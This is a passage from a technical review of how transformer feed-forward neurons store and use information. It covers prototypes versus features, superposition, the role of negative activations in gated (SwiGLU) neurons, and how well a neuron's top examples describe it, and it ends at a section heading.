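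They also measured the change in two ways that didn't rely on pictures. Near the end of training, most outgoing weights were close to $+1$ or $-1$, so they counted how many of the ten digits each unit supported with a positive weight. At small $n$ most units supported three to five digits, while at $n=30$ more than 40% supported only one. They then counted, for each test image, the units whose contribution to the decision was at least 90% of the largest contribution. There were often many at small $n$, but at $n=30$ only the top unit met this threshold for more than 8,000 of the 10,000 images.

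The second measure partly reflects the activation function. Among units with equal outgoing weights, a runner-up at $n=30$ passes the 90% mark only if its pre-activation is within 0.4% of the largest, whereas at $n=2$ it can be 10% lower. The higher power would therefore leave fewer rivals even if the keys were the same. This does not affect the pictures or the count of supported digits. But the training procedure also differed. At $n=20$ and 30, the best results came from a loss that raised errors to roughly the 60th power, compared with the fourth to eighth power at small $n$. Such a loss gives most weight to the largest errors, which may have contributed to the change in the keys.

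Krotov and Hopfield argue that an activation function's growth at large inputs determines whether a network relies on features or prototypes. By this argument, we should not expect prototypes by default in a transformer's feed-forward layer. ReLU is on the feature side of the transition, and GELU and Swish approach ReLU for large inputs. A SwiGLU neuron multiplies two responses, so it can grow like a square, which corresponds to $n=3$ and is still on the feature side.

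The argument does not rule them out, though. The hidden units in these networks had no biases, and a bias can increase the ratio between two units' activations, much as a high power does. Subtracting 8.9 from pre-activations of 10 and 9 leaves 1.1 and 0.1, a ratio of 11 to 1. The networks also took raw pixels as input to a single hidden layer, while a transformer's keys are applied to a normalised sum of many components.

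### What training writes into a key

Gradient descent leaves a record of the training data in each key. In the dual form that Irie and colleagues studied, a weight matrix equals its starting value plus a sum over training steps, where each term combines the layer's input at that step with the error signal the layer received. For one neuron this becomes

$$k_i=k_i^{(0)}+\sum_t e_{ti}\,x_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the input at step $t$, and $e_{ti}$ is positive when a higher pre-activation would have reduced the loss and negative when it would have increased it. A key is thus a blend of inputs, some added and some subtracted. A ReLU neuron that is inactive receives no error signal, so its key accumulates only inputs that activated it at the time. The same reasoning applies to the value, which equals its starting value plus the layer's output error signals, each weighted by the neuron's activation.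 (The identities are exact for plain gradient descent. Optimisers such as Adam, which rescale each coordinate separately, break them.)

A key that blends several training inputs need not resemble any of them. Suppose a key starts at zero and training adds the input $(1,0)$ with weight 0.6 and $(0,1)$ with weight 0.8. The key becomes $(0.6,\,0.8)$. Among inputs of length 1, $(0.6,\,0.8)$ itself activates the neuron most, though it never occurred in training.

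Irie and colleagues recorded all 384,000 inputs to each layer while training a small network on MNIST, then computed the dot product of a test image's representation with each input. For one image of a 6, which the network classified correctly, some training images of 0s scored at least as high as the best-scoring 6s. Summing the dot products for each digit over all training inputs was more informative. Among correctly classified test images, the digit with the highest total matched the network's answer 75% of the time in the first layer and 85% in the last. These totals leave out the error signals, so they measure how closely the inputs resemble the test image, not how much each contributed to the answer. The results suggest that a prediction draws on many training examples and that looking only at the closest few can be misleading.

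If the inputs that enter a key resemble one another, the blend can still be a prototype. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) tested a case that favours this. The data came from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. Each cluster had a centre and one predictive direction, along which the target value varied, and the network was not told which cluster an input came from. A neuron counted as specialised if its input weights lay almost entirely in the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and predictive direction. For gated neurons, both input vectors had to lie almost entirely in the same cluster's plane. The paper then measured how much of each specialised neuron's squared activation came from its own cluster.

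| Activation | Active neurons (of 4,096) | Specialised (% of active) | Over half of squared activation from own cluster (% of specialised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 3,879 | 16 | 66 |
| GELU | 431 | 78 | 46 |
| ReGLU | 406 | 44 | 96 |
| SwiGLU | 249 | 58 | 72 |

Multiplying the last two columns gives the share of active neurons that were both specialised and mainly responsive to their own cluster. This was about 10% for ReLU and just over 40% for the two gated versions. Random weight directions produced almost no specialised neurons. So when the data come in groups, even an activation function on the feature side of Krotov and Hopfield's transition can produce neurons specialised for one group. Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove that, in a simplified ReLU network with very small starting weights, each neuron aligns with one cluster's plane early in training. The neuron's random starting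 direction alone determines which cluster.

These neurons are still not quite prototypes. A specialised key can combine the cluster's centre with the direction along which the target varies, so its response can also depend on where in the cluster an input lies. A key that points mainly along that direction also counts as specialised, but in this experiment inputs from all the clusters vary along it, so the neuron would respond to every cluster. This probably explains why specialisation and selectivity diverge in the table.

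### When a small activation marks the match

All of this assumes that a strong response means a good match. Oursland (2024), in *Neural Networks Use Distance Metrics*, argues instead that a neuron measures how far an input is from a learned pattern, so a small activation marks the match. The mathematical basis is sound. The quantity $|w\cdot x+b|$ is the distance from $x$ to the plane where $w\cdot x+b=0$, multiplied by the length of $w$. With suitable weights, it is also the distance from the mean of a cluster along one of the cluster's main axes, measured in standard deviations. An absolute-value activation computes this quantity. A ReLU outputs zero for every input on one side of the plane, so under this reading all of those inputs match.

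Oursland trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST, 20 times for each activation function, and then altered the pre-activations. Before this change, the ReLU networks had 98.3% accuracy on the training images.

| Change to the ReLU networks' pre-activations | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Multiplied by 10 | 98.3 |
| Reduced to 10% of their size | 98.1 |
| Reduced to 1% of their size | 75.3 |
| Capped at 50% of the maximum | 98.1 |
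| Capped at 10% of the maximum | 87.6 |
| Shifted up by 10% of each unit's range | 96.3 |
| Shifted up by 25% | 81.6 |
| Shifted up by 50% | 32.5 |
| Shifted down by 50% | 72.9 |

Absolute-value networks were even more sensitive to shifts: their accuracy fell from almost 100% to 23% with an upward shift of 25%. Oursland concludes that the networks rely on distances from the zero point and not on the size of large activations.

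The scaling test can't support that conclusion. Multiplying every pre-activation by the same positive number multiplies every ReLU activation, and so every hidden unit's contribution to the ten output scores, by that number. Apart from the effect of output biases, this leaves the ranking of the scores unchanged, and accuracy depends only on the ranking. The result is therefore expected under any reading of the activations. Oursland partly acknowledges this, suggesting that normalising the outputs may hide the effect of scaling, but objects that this would not explain the drop at 1%. Output biases could explain it, because they stay the same size while the hidden units' contributions shrink.

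The shifts also don't distinguish between the two readings. An upward shift activates units that were inactive, so their outgoing weights now affect more images. This hurts performance whether inactivity means "match" or "absent". Capping activations is more informative because it shows that the network barely uses differences among the largest ones. This fits a distance reading, but it also fits a detector whose activation only needs to pass a threshold.

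Oursland concedes that the experiments can't rule out the usual reading, and *Gradient Descent as Implicit EM in Distance-Based Neural Models* (2025) states that the computation is the same under both readings. The choice still matters for the dictionary description. A neuron with zero activation adds nothing to the residual stream, so under the distance reading it would write its value only when its pattern is absent. The selective GPT-2 neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found usually have negative pre-activations, so under this reading they would "match" nearly every input.

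Training can make it correct to read a unit's output as its distance from a prototype. In *Deriving Decoder-Free Sparse Autoencoders from First Principles*, Oursland (2026) trained a single ReLU layer with a loss that is low when at least one unit has a small output, plus penalties that keep units varied and distinct. The units became digit prototypes. A low output means a match in this layer because the loss defines it that way, but the loss for next-word prediction has no such term.

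### Neurons with a centre

A Gaussian activation, $\exp(-(wx+b)^2)$, avoids the ambiguity. It peaks at $x=-b/w$ and falls off on both sides, so each neuron has a centre and responds strongly only to inputs near it. In *From Latent Space to Training Data*, Alba and López-Rubio (2026) tested whether extra loss terms could make each such neuron specialise in a training example. Their networks took a single number as input and had as many hidden neurons as training points, from 3 to 100. The coverage term pulled the nearest centre towards each training point, the separation term pushed centres apart, and the overlap term penalised pairs of neurons that responded to the same input.

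Coverage helped modestly. With 30 points, the share of neurons whose centre was the closest to some training point rose from 28% to 37%, and the error in reconstructing the data from the centres fell by 10%. Separation had mixed effects. The overlap penalty backfired, and with 30 or more points, practically every centre ended up outside the range of the data. Penalising shared responses does not by itself produce prototypes, because a neuron that responds to nothing can't overlap with another, and the easiest way to reduce the penalty was to move the centres away from the data.

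The study is weaker evidence about what neurons learn without such terms, because the networks had hardly learned anything. The target values were random numbers between 0 and 1, so a network that always output 0.5 would have an average squared error of about 0.083. With 30 or more points, the trained networks' average error was between 0.084 and 0.091. The random starting weights put about half of the centres below zero, outside the data's range, and 52% were still outside it after standard training on 100 points. Alba and López-Rubio note that the penalty barely changed the fit, but the networks fit the data poorly even without it, so they had little accuracy to lose.

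### More features than dimensions

Each input in these experiments was one digit, one point or a member of one cluster, but a position in a text can have many features at once, such as being in French, inside a quotation and part of a person's name. Most of these features are absent most of the time, and there may be far more of them than a layer has neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied how a network behaves under these conditions in *Toy Models of Superposition*.

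Their model receives $n$ feature values, compresses them into $m$ numbers with a matrix $W$, and tries to recover them:

$$h=Wx,\qquad x'=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h+b).$$

Each feature is zero with probability $S$ and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1, and the loss weights each feature's squared error by its importance. Without the ReLU, the model represents the $m$ most important features in orthogonal directions and drops the rest. With the ReLU, the result depends on sparsity. With five features in two dimensions, the model learned the same solution as without the ReLU when features were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four features in two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it stored all five, with their directions forming a pentagon.

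An example with two features and one dimension shows why. Setting $W=(1,0)$ stores only the first feature, while $W=(1,-1)$ stores both. With the second setting, if only the first feature is present, with value 1, then $h=1$ and the two outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the model recovers the input perfectly. If both features are present with value 1, they cancel and the model recovers neither.

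Let $p=1-S$ be the probability that a feature is present, and let both features be equally important. Dropping one and always guessing its average gives a loss of $p/3-p^2/4$. Sharing gives a loss of $p^2/3$, because errors occur only when both features are present, so sharing is better when $p$ is below $4/7$. At $p=0.1$, the loss is 0.003 with sharing and 0.031 without it. When Elhage and colleagues varied sparsity and relative importance, the best arrangement changed abruptly.

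Sharing causes interference in any key that reads the stored vector. In the pentagon, neighbouring features are 72 degrees apart, so a key that points along one feature also responds to each neighbour, at 0.31 of full strength. A bias of −0.31 cancels the response to a neighbour that occurs alone. But if both neighbours occur together, their sum points along the middle feature's direction, with length 0.62. In a transformer with nothing else in the stream, normalisation would stretch that sum to the standard length, and the neuron would respond to it just as it does to the middle feature.

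The toy model's hidden layer has no activation function, so its axes have no special status. One can rotate $h$ and undo the rotation in the weights that read it. Elhage and colleagues say the residual stream's axes have no special status either. The hidden layer of a feed-forward block is different because its non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, which encourages features to line up with neurons. They may still not line up if there are too many features.

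In a further experiment by the same team, the hidden units did have a ReLU, and the network had to output the absolute value of each of many sparse features. A separate circuit for each feature would need two neurons, one for each sign, and the network had too few. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that several neurons jointly computed each output, and that a neuron active for one feature could also push up an unrelated output. Another neuron pushed that output down, and the final ReLU removed whatever was left below zero. Crediting the first neuron with its contribution to the unrelated output would be arithmetically correct, but it would describe an error that the rest of the circuit cancels.

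### When features share neurons

Sparsity favours sharing in the toy model, but later theory makes the condition more specific. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) analyses a related model with a quadratic activation, in which features have mean zero. As Shi and colleagues report its result, sharing is optimal for features of intermediate importance only if the average fourth power of a feature's value is more than three times the square of its average square. Below that threshold, each feature gets a whole dimension or none. A feature that is equally likely to be $+1$ or $-1$ when present meets the condition if it is present less than a third of the time. Sharing also occurred under a narrower range of conditions in this model than in that of Elhage and colleagues, so neither model's numerical boundary should be applied to a transformer. Even with sharing, some features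 may not be stored. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes full representation from partial representation, in which the stored features overlap and others are still left out.

Neurons can mix features even when a network has enough room to give every feature its own direction. Shi and colleagues discuss work by Lecomte and colleagues (2024) on how this happens. Random starting weights can place several features closest to the same neuron, and some forms of regularisation or noise then preserve that arrangement. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is not proof of superposition, because rotating perfectly orthogonal features away from the neuron axes would also produce such neurons.

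The starting weights also affect which features share a neuron. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) compared pairs of toy models that were trained on the same 64 features and differed only in their random initialisation. Many features appeared in both models but were spread differently across the neurons, and almost no neuron had a correlation of 0.5 or more with any neuron in the other model. The models with 16 and 32 neurons matched considerably better when the comparison used features extracted by sparse autoencoders instead of neurons. A similar effect may partly explain why Gurnee and colleagues found so few neurons that recur across GPT-2 models.

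## Weights and sign tests: what gates and negative activations change

Most of the small networks in these experiments used ReLU, so their hidden units could not have negative activations. The dictionary description depends on this, because if a neuron can only add its value or leave it out, one description, such as "promotes these tokens", covers everything it does. A softmax memory has the same property, because its weights are always positive.

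A negative activation subtracts the value, so the neuron suppresses the tokens it would otherwise promote. In the earlier three-neuron example, neuron 1 had the value $(4,-2)$ and favoured token A over token B. With an activation of −2, it would contribute $(-8,\,4)$ and favour B.

In a plain GELU layer the effect is small, because GELU never falls below about −0.17. Gated layers have no such limit.

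### Two routes to a negative activation

The activation of a SwiGLU neuron is $\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u)$. Call $x\cdot g$ the gate response and $x\cdot u$ the linear response. Either one can make the activation negative:

| Gate response | Swish of gate response | Linear response | Activation | Value is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.76 | 3 | 5.28 | added |
| 2 | 1.76 | −3 | −5.28 | subtracted |
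| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.54 | subtracted |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.54 | added |

A negative activation can be as strong as a positive one when the gate is open (its response is positive). When the gate response is negative, a negative activation is weaker because Swish never falls below −0.28. The activation is then at most 0.28 times the size of the linear response.

Swish also returns towards zero as the gate response becomes more negative. At a gate response of −6, Swish is only −0.015, so the neuron is almost off, whereas at −1 the neuron still contributes. GeGLU uses GELU instead of Swish and behaves similarly, but with a shallower dip below zero. ReGLU uses ReLU, so its activations can be negative only when the gate is open.

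### A sign that depends on convention

Reversing both the linear input vector and the value changes nothing in the layer's output:

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g)\,\big(x\cdot(-u)\big)\,(-v)=\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u)\,v .$$

Reversing the signs of a neuron's linear weights and value vector is the earlier rescaling symmetry with $c=-1$. The activation changes sign on every input, but the contribution stays the same. For example, with the table's gate response of 2 and linear response of −3, a neuron with value $(1,0)$ contributes $(-5.28,\,0)$. After the reversal, the linear response is 3, the activation is 5.28, and the value is $(-1,0)$, so the contribution is still $(-5.28,\,0)$. One researcher could therefore correctly report that the neuron promotes A and is negatively active here, while another could correctly report that it suppresses A and is positively active.

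If the starting weights come from a distribution symmetric around zero, training is equally likely to produce either version. The gate vector's sign can't be flipped this way, because Swish turns 2 into 1.76 but −2 into −0.24.

Two neurons in an early layer of OLMo 7B, an open language model, illustrate the two versions. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the neurons' vectors with the model's token embeddings. One neuron is active on "Egypt", and all three of its vectors match that token. The other is active on "Italy", and its gate vector matches that token, but its linear input vector and value match only after a change of sign. The value alone would suggest a neuron that pushes the stream away from "Italy". But if the input contains the Italy direction, the linear response is negative, so the neuron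 subtracts a vector that points away from "Italy" and thereby adds to that direction. (These are quick readings of the weights, and Gerstner and Schütze did not test them further.)

The sign of an activation therefore has no meaning unless one also states the signs of $u$ and $v$. Reversing both vectors leaves the cosine between them unchanged but flips the sign of each one's cosine with $g$, so only the size of the cosines with $g$ is meaningful on its own.

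Gurnee and colleagues multiplied the values of GPT-2 neurons by the unembedding to get a score for each token. They call a neuron a prediction neuron if a few tokens score far above the rest, and a suppression neuron if a few score far below. This works in GPT-2, which is ungated, because a GELU neuron's large activations are always positive. A gated neuron can also have large negative activations, which reverse the effect of the scores, so the same scores could indicate either type.

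Gerstner and Schütze guess the usual sign of the activation from the cosine between $g$ and $u$. If the two vectors point in similar directions, an input that opens the gate also tends to give a positive linear response. The product of this cosine and the skew of the token scores doesn't depend on the convention. Gerstner and Schütze call the guess not very trustworthy, and one of their case studies contradicts it.

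### Input and output weights in 12 models

Gerstner and Schütze's main method uses only the weights. For each neuron, they compute the cosines between the gate vector, the linear input vector and the value. This takes less than a minute per model. They applied it to 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families, each with roughly half a billion to nine billion parameters.

They sort neurons into six classes by the cosine between $u$ and $v$ and the size of the cosine between $g$ and $v$. Any cosine between −0.5 and 0.5 counts as near zero. The shares in this table are for OLMo 7B, which has 352,256 neurons:

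| Class | $\cos(u,v)$ | Size of $\cos(g,v)$ | Main effect with an open gate | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | Positive | Large | Strengthens a direction that both input vectors read | 0.07 |
| Conditional enrichment | Positive | Near zero | Strengthens the direction of $u$ if the gate's condition holds | 34.7 |
| Depletion | Negative | Large | Weakens a direction that both input vectors read | 0.24 |
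| Conditional depletion | Negative | Near zero | Weakens the direction of $u$ if the gate's condition holds | 3.5 |
| Proportional change | Near zero | Large | Adds or subtracts the direction of $g$, in proportion to the linear response | 6.8 |
| Orthogonal output | Near zero | Near zero | Writes a direction that neither input vector reads | 54.6 |

Suppose $u$ and $v$ both point towards the token "review" and $g$ detects that a verb is likely to come next, which makes this a conditional enrichment neuron. If the gate is open and the stream leans towards "review", the neuron strengthens that tendency. If the gate is open and the stream leans away, the linear response is negative, so the neuron subtracts $v$ and the stream leans away even more.

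About 45% of OLMo 7B's neurons write along a direction they read, meaning they belong to a class other than orthogonal output. In Llama 3.2 3B the share is 25%, rising to 50% in layers 7–11, and more than four fifths of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In all 12 models, the median cosine between $u$ and $v$ is positive in the earlier layers and negative in the last ones.

These shares depend heavily on the threshold. A cosine of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, so only a quarter of the value's squared length needs to lie along the input vector. Such a neuron can add much that is new, as in Gerstner and Schütze's example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

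But the 0.5 threshold is also far above chance. Two random vectors in OLMo 7B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016 in absolute value, yet a neuron with a cosine of 0.4 counts as orthogonal. Gerstner and Schütze found no separate cluster of neurons around zero, and many orthogonal output neurons belonged to clusters centred on positive or negative cosines. The trend in the medians across layers doesn't depend on the threshold.

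### Two input vectors, one concept

In most neurons the gate vector and the linear input vector are nearly orthogonal, but they can still detect the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze found several neurons in which this happens, a pattern they call double checking.

In their two-dimensional example, $g=(1,0)$, $u=(0,1)$, and the concept points along $(1,1)$. The two vectors are orthogonal, yet each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. If both vectors were $(1,0)$, the neuron would be active wherever the first coordinate is positive, which is half of the plane. With the two different vectors, it is active only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. (These regions leave out the small positive activations that occur when both responses are negative.) Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this added precision explains why so many neurons have near-orthogonal input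 vectors.

But an input that passes only one check can still give the neuron a nonzero activation. For the input $(1,1)$ the activation is $\mathrm{Swish}(1)\times 1=0.73$. For $(1,-1)$ the gate is equally open but the linear response is −1, so the activation is −0.73. The neuron then subtracts its value as strongly as it would add it for a perfect match.

This follows from the geometry of the product. At large positive gate responses Swish barely changes its input, so the activation is close to $(x\cdot g)(x\cdot u)$. Normalisation fixes the input's length at $\sqrt d$. Writing $c$ for the cosine between $g$ and $u$, the largest and smallest possible values of the product are

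$$\frac{1+c}{2}\,d\,\|g\|\,\|u\|\qquad\text{and}\qquad-\frac{1-c}{2}\,d\,\|g\|\,\|u\| .$$

The maximum occurs when the input points halfway between the directions of $g$ and $u$, and the minimum when it points halfway between those of $g$ and $-u$. When $c$ is zero, the two extremes are equally strong. The closest thing to a prototype in such a neuron is therefore a pair of perpendicular directions, one for each sign, and neither is a vector stored in the weights.

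Even when a neuron's weights allow both positive and negative activations, real text may not produce strong activations of both signs. One orthogonal output neuron in OLMo 7B, with $c=-0.03$, promotes "there" when it is positively active, for example after "here or". Across 20 million tokens of the model's training data, its highest activation was 14.41 and its lowest only −2.31. Finding out which signs matter therefore requires measuring activations on text.

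### A neuron that reverses its role

That neuron is one of six that Gerstner and Schütze studied in detail, one from each class. For each, they looked at the tokens that best matched its vectors and at the texts that gave the most positive and most negative activations.

The proportional change neuron shows why looking only at positive activations can mislead. Its activations ranged from −6.14 to 2.67. Its value points away from the token "when", so negative activations promote that token, often after "at" in texts that call for a phrase such as "at once". A list of the neuron's most positive activations would show only its weaker effect, which is to suppress "when".

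The depletion neuron is harder to interpret. Its gate vector and value both point away from "again", while its linear input vector points towards it. Gerstner and Schütze describe three situations:

| Gate response | Linear response | Activation | Typical texts | Effect on "again" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive, up to 5.12 | Often punctuation, followed by "meanwhile" or "instead" | Suppresses |
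| Positive | Negative | Negative, down to −3.48 | No obvious connection to "again" | Promotes |
| Slightly negative | Positive | Weakly negative | "Again" is plausible, for example after "once" | Promotes |

When both responses are positive, the stream contains evidence for and against "again", and the neuron suppresses "again". When only the gate response is positive, the stream points away from "again". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that this can result from accidental interference from unrelated concepts. The neuron then reduces this unwarranted tendency. In both cases the neuron weakens the direction it reads most strongly, as its class implies.

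When the gate response is slightly negative, the neuron's effect reverses, and it strengthens the residual stream's existing tendency towards "again". This happens only because Swish is negative for such inputs; a ReGLU neuron with the same weights would add nothing.

The same neuron is an exception to the rule for guessing the usual sign of a neuron's activations. The cosine between its gate vector and linear input vector is −0.72, so its activations should be mostly negative, but they are often positive.

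These cases show that such behaviour exists, but not how common it is. The six neurons come from a group of about 1,700 prediction and suppression neurons, or 0.5% of the model's neurons. Gerstner and Schütze chose most of the six because their values affected a small set of tokens especially sharply. All six are in the last few layers, where a value is easiest to read as tokens. Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge that the selection could be called cherry-picking, and that neurons in earlier layers or with several meanings may be harder to interpret. They also inferred the neurons' effects on predictions from weights and example texts, rather than by altering the neurons.

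### When the gate is usually closed

Oh and colleagues tested how well weights alone reveal a neuron's behaviour. They measured how a small change in the stream changes each neuron's activation and averaged this over many positions in real text. For a SwiGLU neuron, and leaving out the effect of normalisation, the sensitivity to the input is

$$\mathrm{Swish}(x\cdot g)\,u+\mathrm{Swish}'(x\cdot g)\,(x\cdot u)\,g .$$

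If the gate response is usually negative, the first term is usually a negative multiple of $u$. A neuron whose linear input vector and value point in similar directions looks like an enrichment neuron, but in this case it counteracts changes along $u$.

The two readings can give almost entirely opposite results. In the first layer of OLMo 1B, $u$ and $v$ point in opposing directions in only one neuron in 200, so the weights suggest that nearly all the neurons strengthen what they read, but by the averaged measure all but one in 200 oppose it. In the early layers, agreement between the two measures fell from 80% to 17% during training, while the share of neurons with a negative average gate value rose from 18% to 84%.

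Several controls suggest that negative gate values cause the disagreement. Oh and colleagues trained ungated models of two sizes, and in these the two measures agreed for 96–99% of neurons. In a ReGLU model, where the gate value can't be negative, they agreed for 97%. When the researchers left out the sensitivity at positions with a negative gate response, agreement rose to 90–92% in every gated model.

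OLMo 1B is one of the 12 models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, so this finding qualifies their account of enrichment in early layers. The term describes what these neurons do when the gate is open. Averaged over ordinary text, many of them do the opposite, although the Swish factor is small at most of those positions. We can't tell from such an average what a neuron does on the few texts that activate it most, or from the weights how rare those texts are.

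The finding may also explain part of an apparent difference between gated and ungated models. Gerstner and Schütze found depletion mainly in late layers, but the neurons that would count as depletion neurons in GPT-2 are mostly in earlier layers. Early neurons in OLMo 1B also oppose what they read, by the averaged measure.

### Clamping the negative side

If negative gate responses matter, removing them should harm the model's performance. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong, Ning and colleagues, 2025) tested this in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B v0.3 and Qwen3 8B Base.

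Kong and colleagues first selected neurons whose gate responses had an unusual distribution. They collected each neuron's responses to Wikipedia text, rescaled them to mean zero and variance one, and compared them with a normal distribution using the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one has to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. Neurons with a large distance tend to respond very differently to similar inputs. They also ranked neurons directly by this tendency, and in each layer of Llama, the top 1% under the two rankings shared 80% to 91% of their members.

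The intervention set every negative gate response of the selected neurons to zero and left positive ones unchanged. This differs from removing negative activations because it keeps the strong negative activations that occur when the gate is open, and removes the weak positive ones that occur when the gate response and the response it multiplies are both negative.

The researchers compared this clamp with two controls. One clamped the same number of randomly chosen neurons. The other clamped neurons with the smallest Wasserstein distances, adding more until the model's perplexity matched. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text; it is the exponential of the average loss per token.)

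Clamping the top 2% of neurons in each layer doubled the perplexity of Llama and Mistral, and clamping 5% did the same to Qwen. Clamping random neurons had a much smaller effect. To match the damage from the top 1%, the researchers had to clamp about 50% of neurons at random in Mistral and 20% in Qwen. For Llama, they report 35% in one passage but 40% in a figure caption and elsewhere, and their score tables don't show which is right.

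They then tested grammar with pairs of nearly identical sentences, only one of which is grammatical. A model is correct if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. One set of pairs, BLiMP, covers 13 broad areas of grammar. Another, TSE, focuses on three: agreement between subject and verb, reflexive pronouns, and words such as "ever" that usually need a negative context. Eight other benchmarks cover science questions, common sense, reading comprehension and truthfulness.

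| Model | Test | Unchanged (%) | Top 1% clamped (%) | Matched control (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | BLiMP | 81.2 | 77.5 | 81.5 |
| Llama | TSE | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 |
| Llama | Average of eight others | 73.8 | 69.9 | 63.3 |
| Mistral | BLiMP | 83.3 | 77.9 | 82.8 |
| Mistral | TSE | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 |
| Mistral | Average of eight others | 73.2 | 72.3 | 65.1 |
| Qwen | BLiMP | 82.5 | 80.6 | 81.3 |
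| Qwen | TSE | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 |
| Qwen | Average of eight others | 74.9 | 72.9 | 73.2 |

Clamping random neurons changed none of these figures by more than 0.3 points.

In Llama and Mistral, clamping 1% of neurons brought TSE accuracy close to chance, while the matched control slightly improved it. On every other benchmark except TruthfulQA, the matched control did more harm. The two groups of neurons therefore differ in what they support, not only in how much they matter. The damage to grammar was uneven, though, since BLiMP scores fell by only 4 to 5 points. In Llama, the extra prediction errors were mostly on determiners, punctuation, auxiliary verbs and particles.

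Qwen doesn't show the reversal. The top neurons did more harm than the control on four of the eight other benchmarks and less on the remaining four, and the averages are almost equal. The difference on grammar is also much smaller than in the other two models.

Both groups lost only their negative gate responses, so the comparison is better evidence about which neurons support grammar than about whether their negative or positive responses do. Settling the second question would also require removing the same neurons' positive responses and testing grammar again. Kong and colleagues did remove the positive responses but report only the effect on perplexity, which was larger than the effect of removing the negative ones.

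Another of their experiments isolates the effect of sign better, by making the negative outputs of Swish positive instead of removing them. Doing this to 2% of neurons raised perplexity from 6.50 to 2,277, while removal only doubled it. Flipping the sign preserves the size of each contribution, so a change in the overall length of the stream is unlikely to explain the damage. It does move each contribution twice as far from its original value as removal would, so some extra damage is expected. But it also did more harm than removing all the positive responses of the same neurons, even though those carry much larger signals.

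A neuron in Pythia 1.4B, an ungated model with GELU, suggests how negative activations could carry information. Kong and colleagues looked for pairs of similar inputs with very different pre-activations. Most involved function words, such as "for" and "the", and in eight of the ten most separated pairs both pre-activations were negative. GELU turns −0.75 into −0.17 but −3 into −0.004, so the neuron can subtract some of its value vector for one input and add almost nothing for the other. A researcher who looks only for positive activations would call it inactive on both.

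Such pairs were less common in Llama. They were most common in the early layers, where clamping also did the most harm to grammar. Kong and colleagues treat this correlation as only suggestive, because the clamp erases the differences between two negative responses and would be expected to do more damage wherever those differences are common.

### What a label for a gated neuron needs

A label such as "promotes *when*" is incomplete for a gated neuron. The value gives a direction, but the gate vector and the linear input vector together determine whether the neuron adds or subtracts it. The label therefore has to describe both of these vectors, using the same sign convention as the value.

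Labelling only one of a gated neuron's two input vectors does not determine the sign of the neuron's activation. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses the gate vector because the gate's activation is mostly positive, but the linear response can be positive or negative when the gate is open.

The label also needs a separate description for each sign of the activation. For the "when" neuron, it could read as follows:

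- **Gate vector:** points away from "when".
- **Linear input vector:** points away from time-related words such as "dates".
- **Negative activation:** the text calls for a time expression that the model is not yet predicting; the neuron promotes "when".
- **Positive activation:** neither "when" nor a time-related word is likely; the neuron suppresses "when" further.

The texts for these descriptions have to come from both ends of the activation ranking, because reversing $u$ and $v$ would swap the top and the bottom. Even two descriptions may be too few. The "again" neuron, for example, has negative activations in two unrelated kinds of text, one with an open gate and one with a slightly negative gate response, and a single list of negative activations would mix them. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), a tool for inspecting gated neurons, therefore distinguishes all four combinations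 of signs.

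## Labelling studies: how far a neuron's top examples describe it

Even with separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, a neuron's label rests on a handful of texts, usually those on which the neuron is most active. Geva and colleagues relied on such examples to study what keys and values store.

### Patterns in 160 keys

Their model had 16 layers with 4,096 ReLU neurons each and was trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia articles. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer. They computed each neuron's activation at every position in the training text and kept the 25 highest, each with the part of the sentence up to that position. A graduate student then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 examples.

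The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Between 65% and 80% of the examples fitted at least one pattern. In layers 1–9, most patterns were shallow, such as a shared last word. One first-layer neuron's examples all ended in "substitutes". In the higher layers, more patterns concerned meaning. One last-layer neuron's examples were about TV shows.

A second test supports this difference without relying on annotators. Geva and colleagues deleted single tokens from the top 50 examples of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first, but it had less effect in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

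Only one person labelled each neuron, and the study did not compare the results with a control, such as random sentences or the top examples of a random direction.

### Why several patterns count against a prototype

Keys average 3.6 patterns each, which weakens the idea that each key stores a single prototype. But patterns can overlap, so they aren't necessarily unrelated concepts. For one neuron in layer 5, 21 of the 25 examples end in "press" and four concern news or the media, with three in both groups. The 21 examples use "press" in different senses, including players who press a button, a statement to the press and a wrestling move called a Gorilla press. Three examples fit neither pattern. Two of these end in "switched", but a pattern needs at least three examples.

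A key that blends several inputs, as in the small-network experiments, can have several patterns. If the key is the sum of four equally long, mutually orthogonal directions, an input that matches one of them exactly has a cosine of only 0.5 with the key. The top examples could then fall into four groups, and the key would not closely resemble any of them.

### From a key's pattern to a value's token

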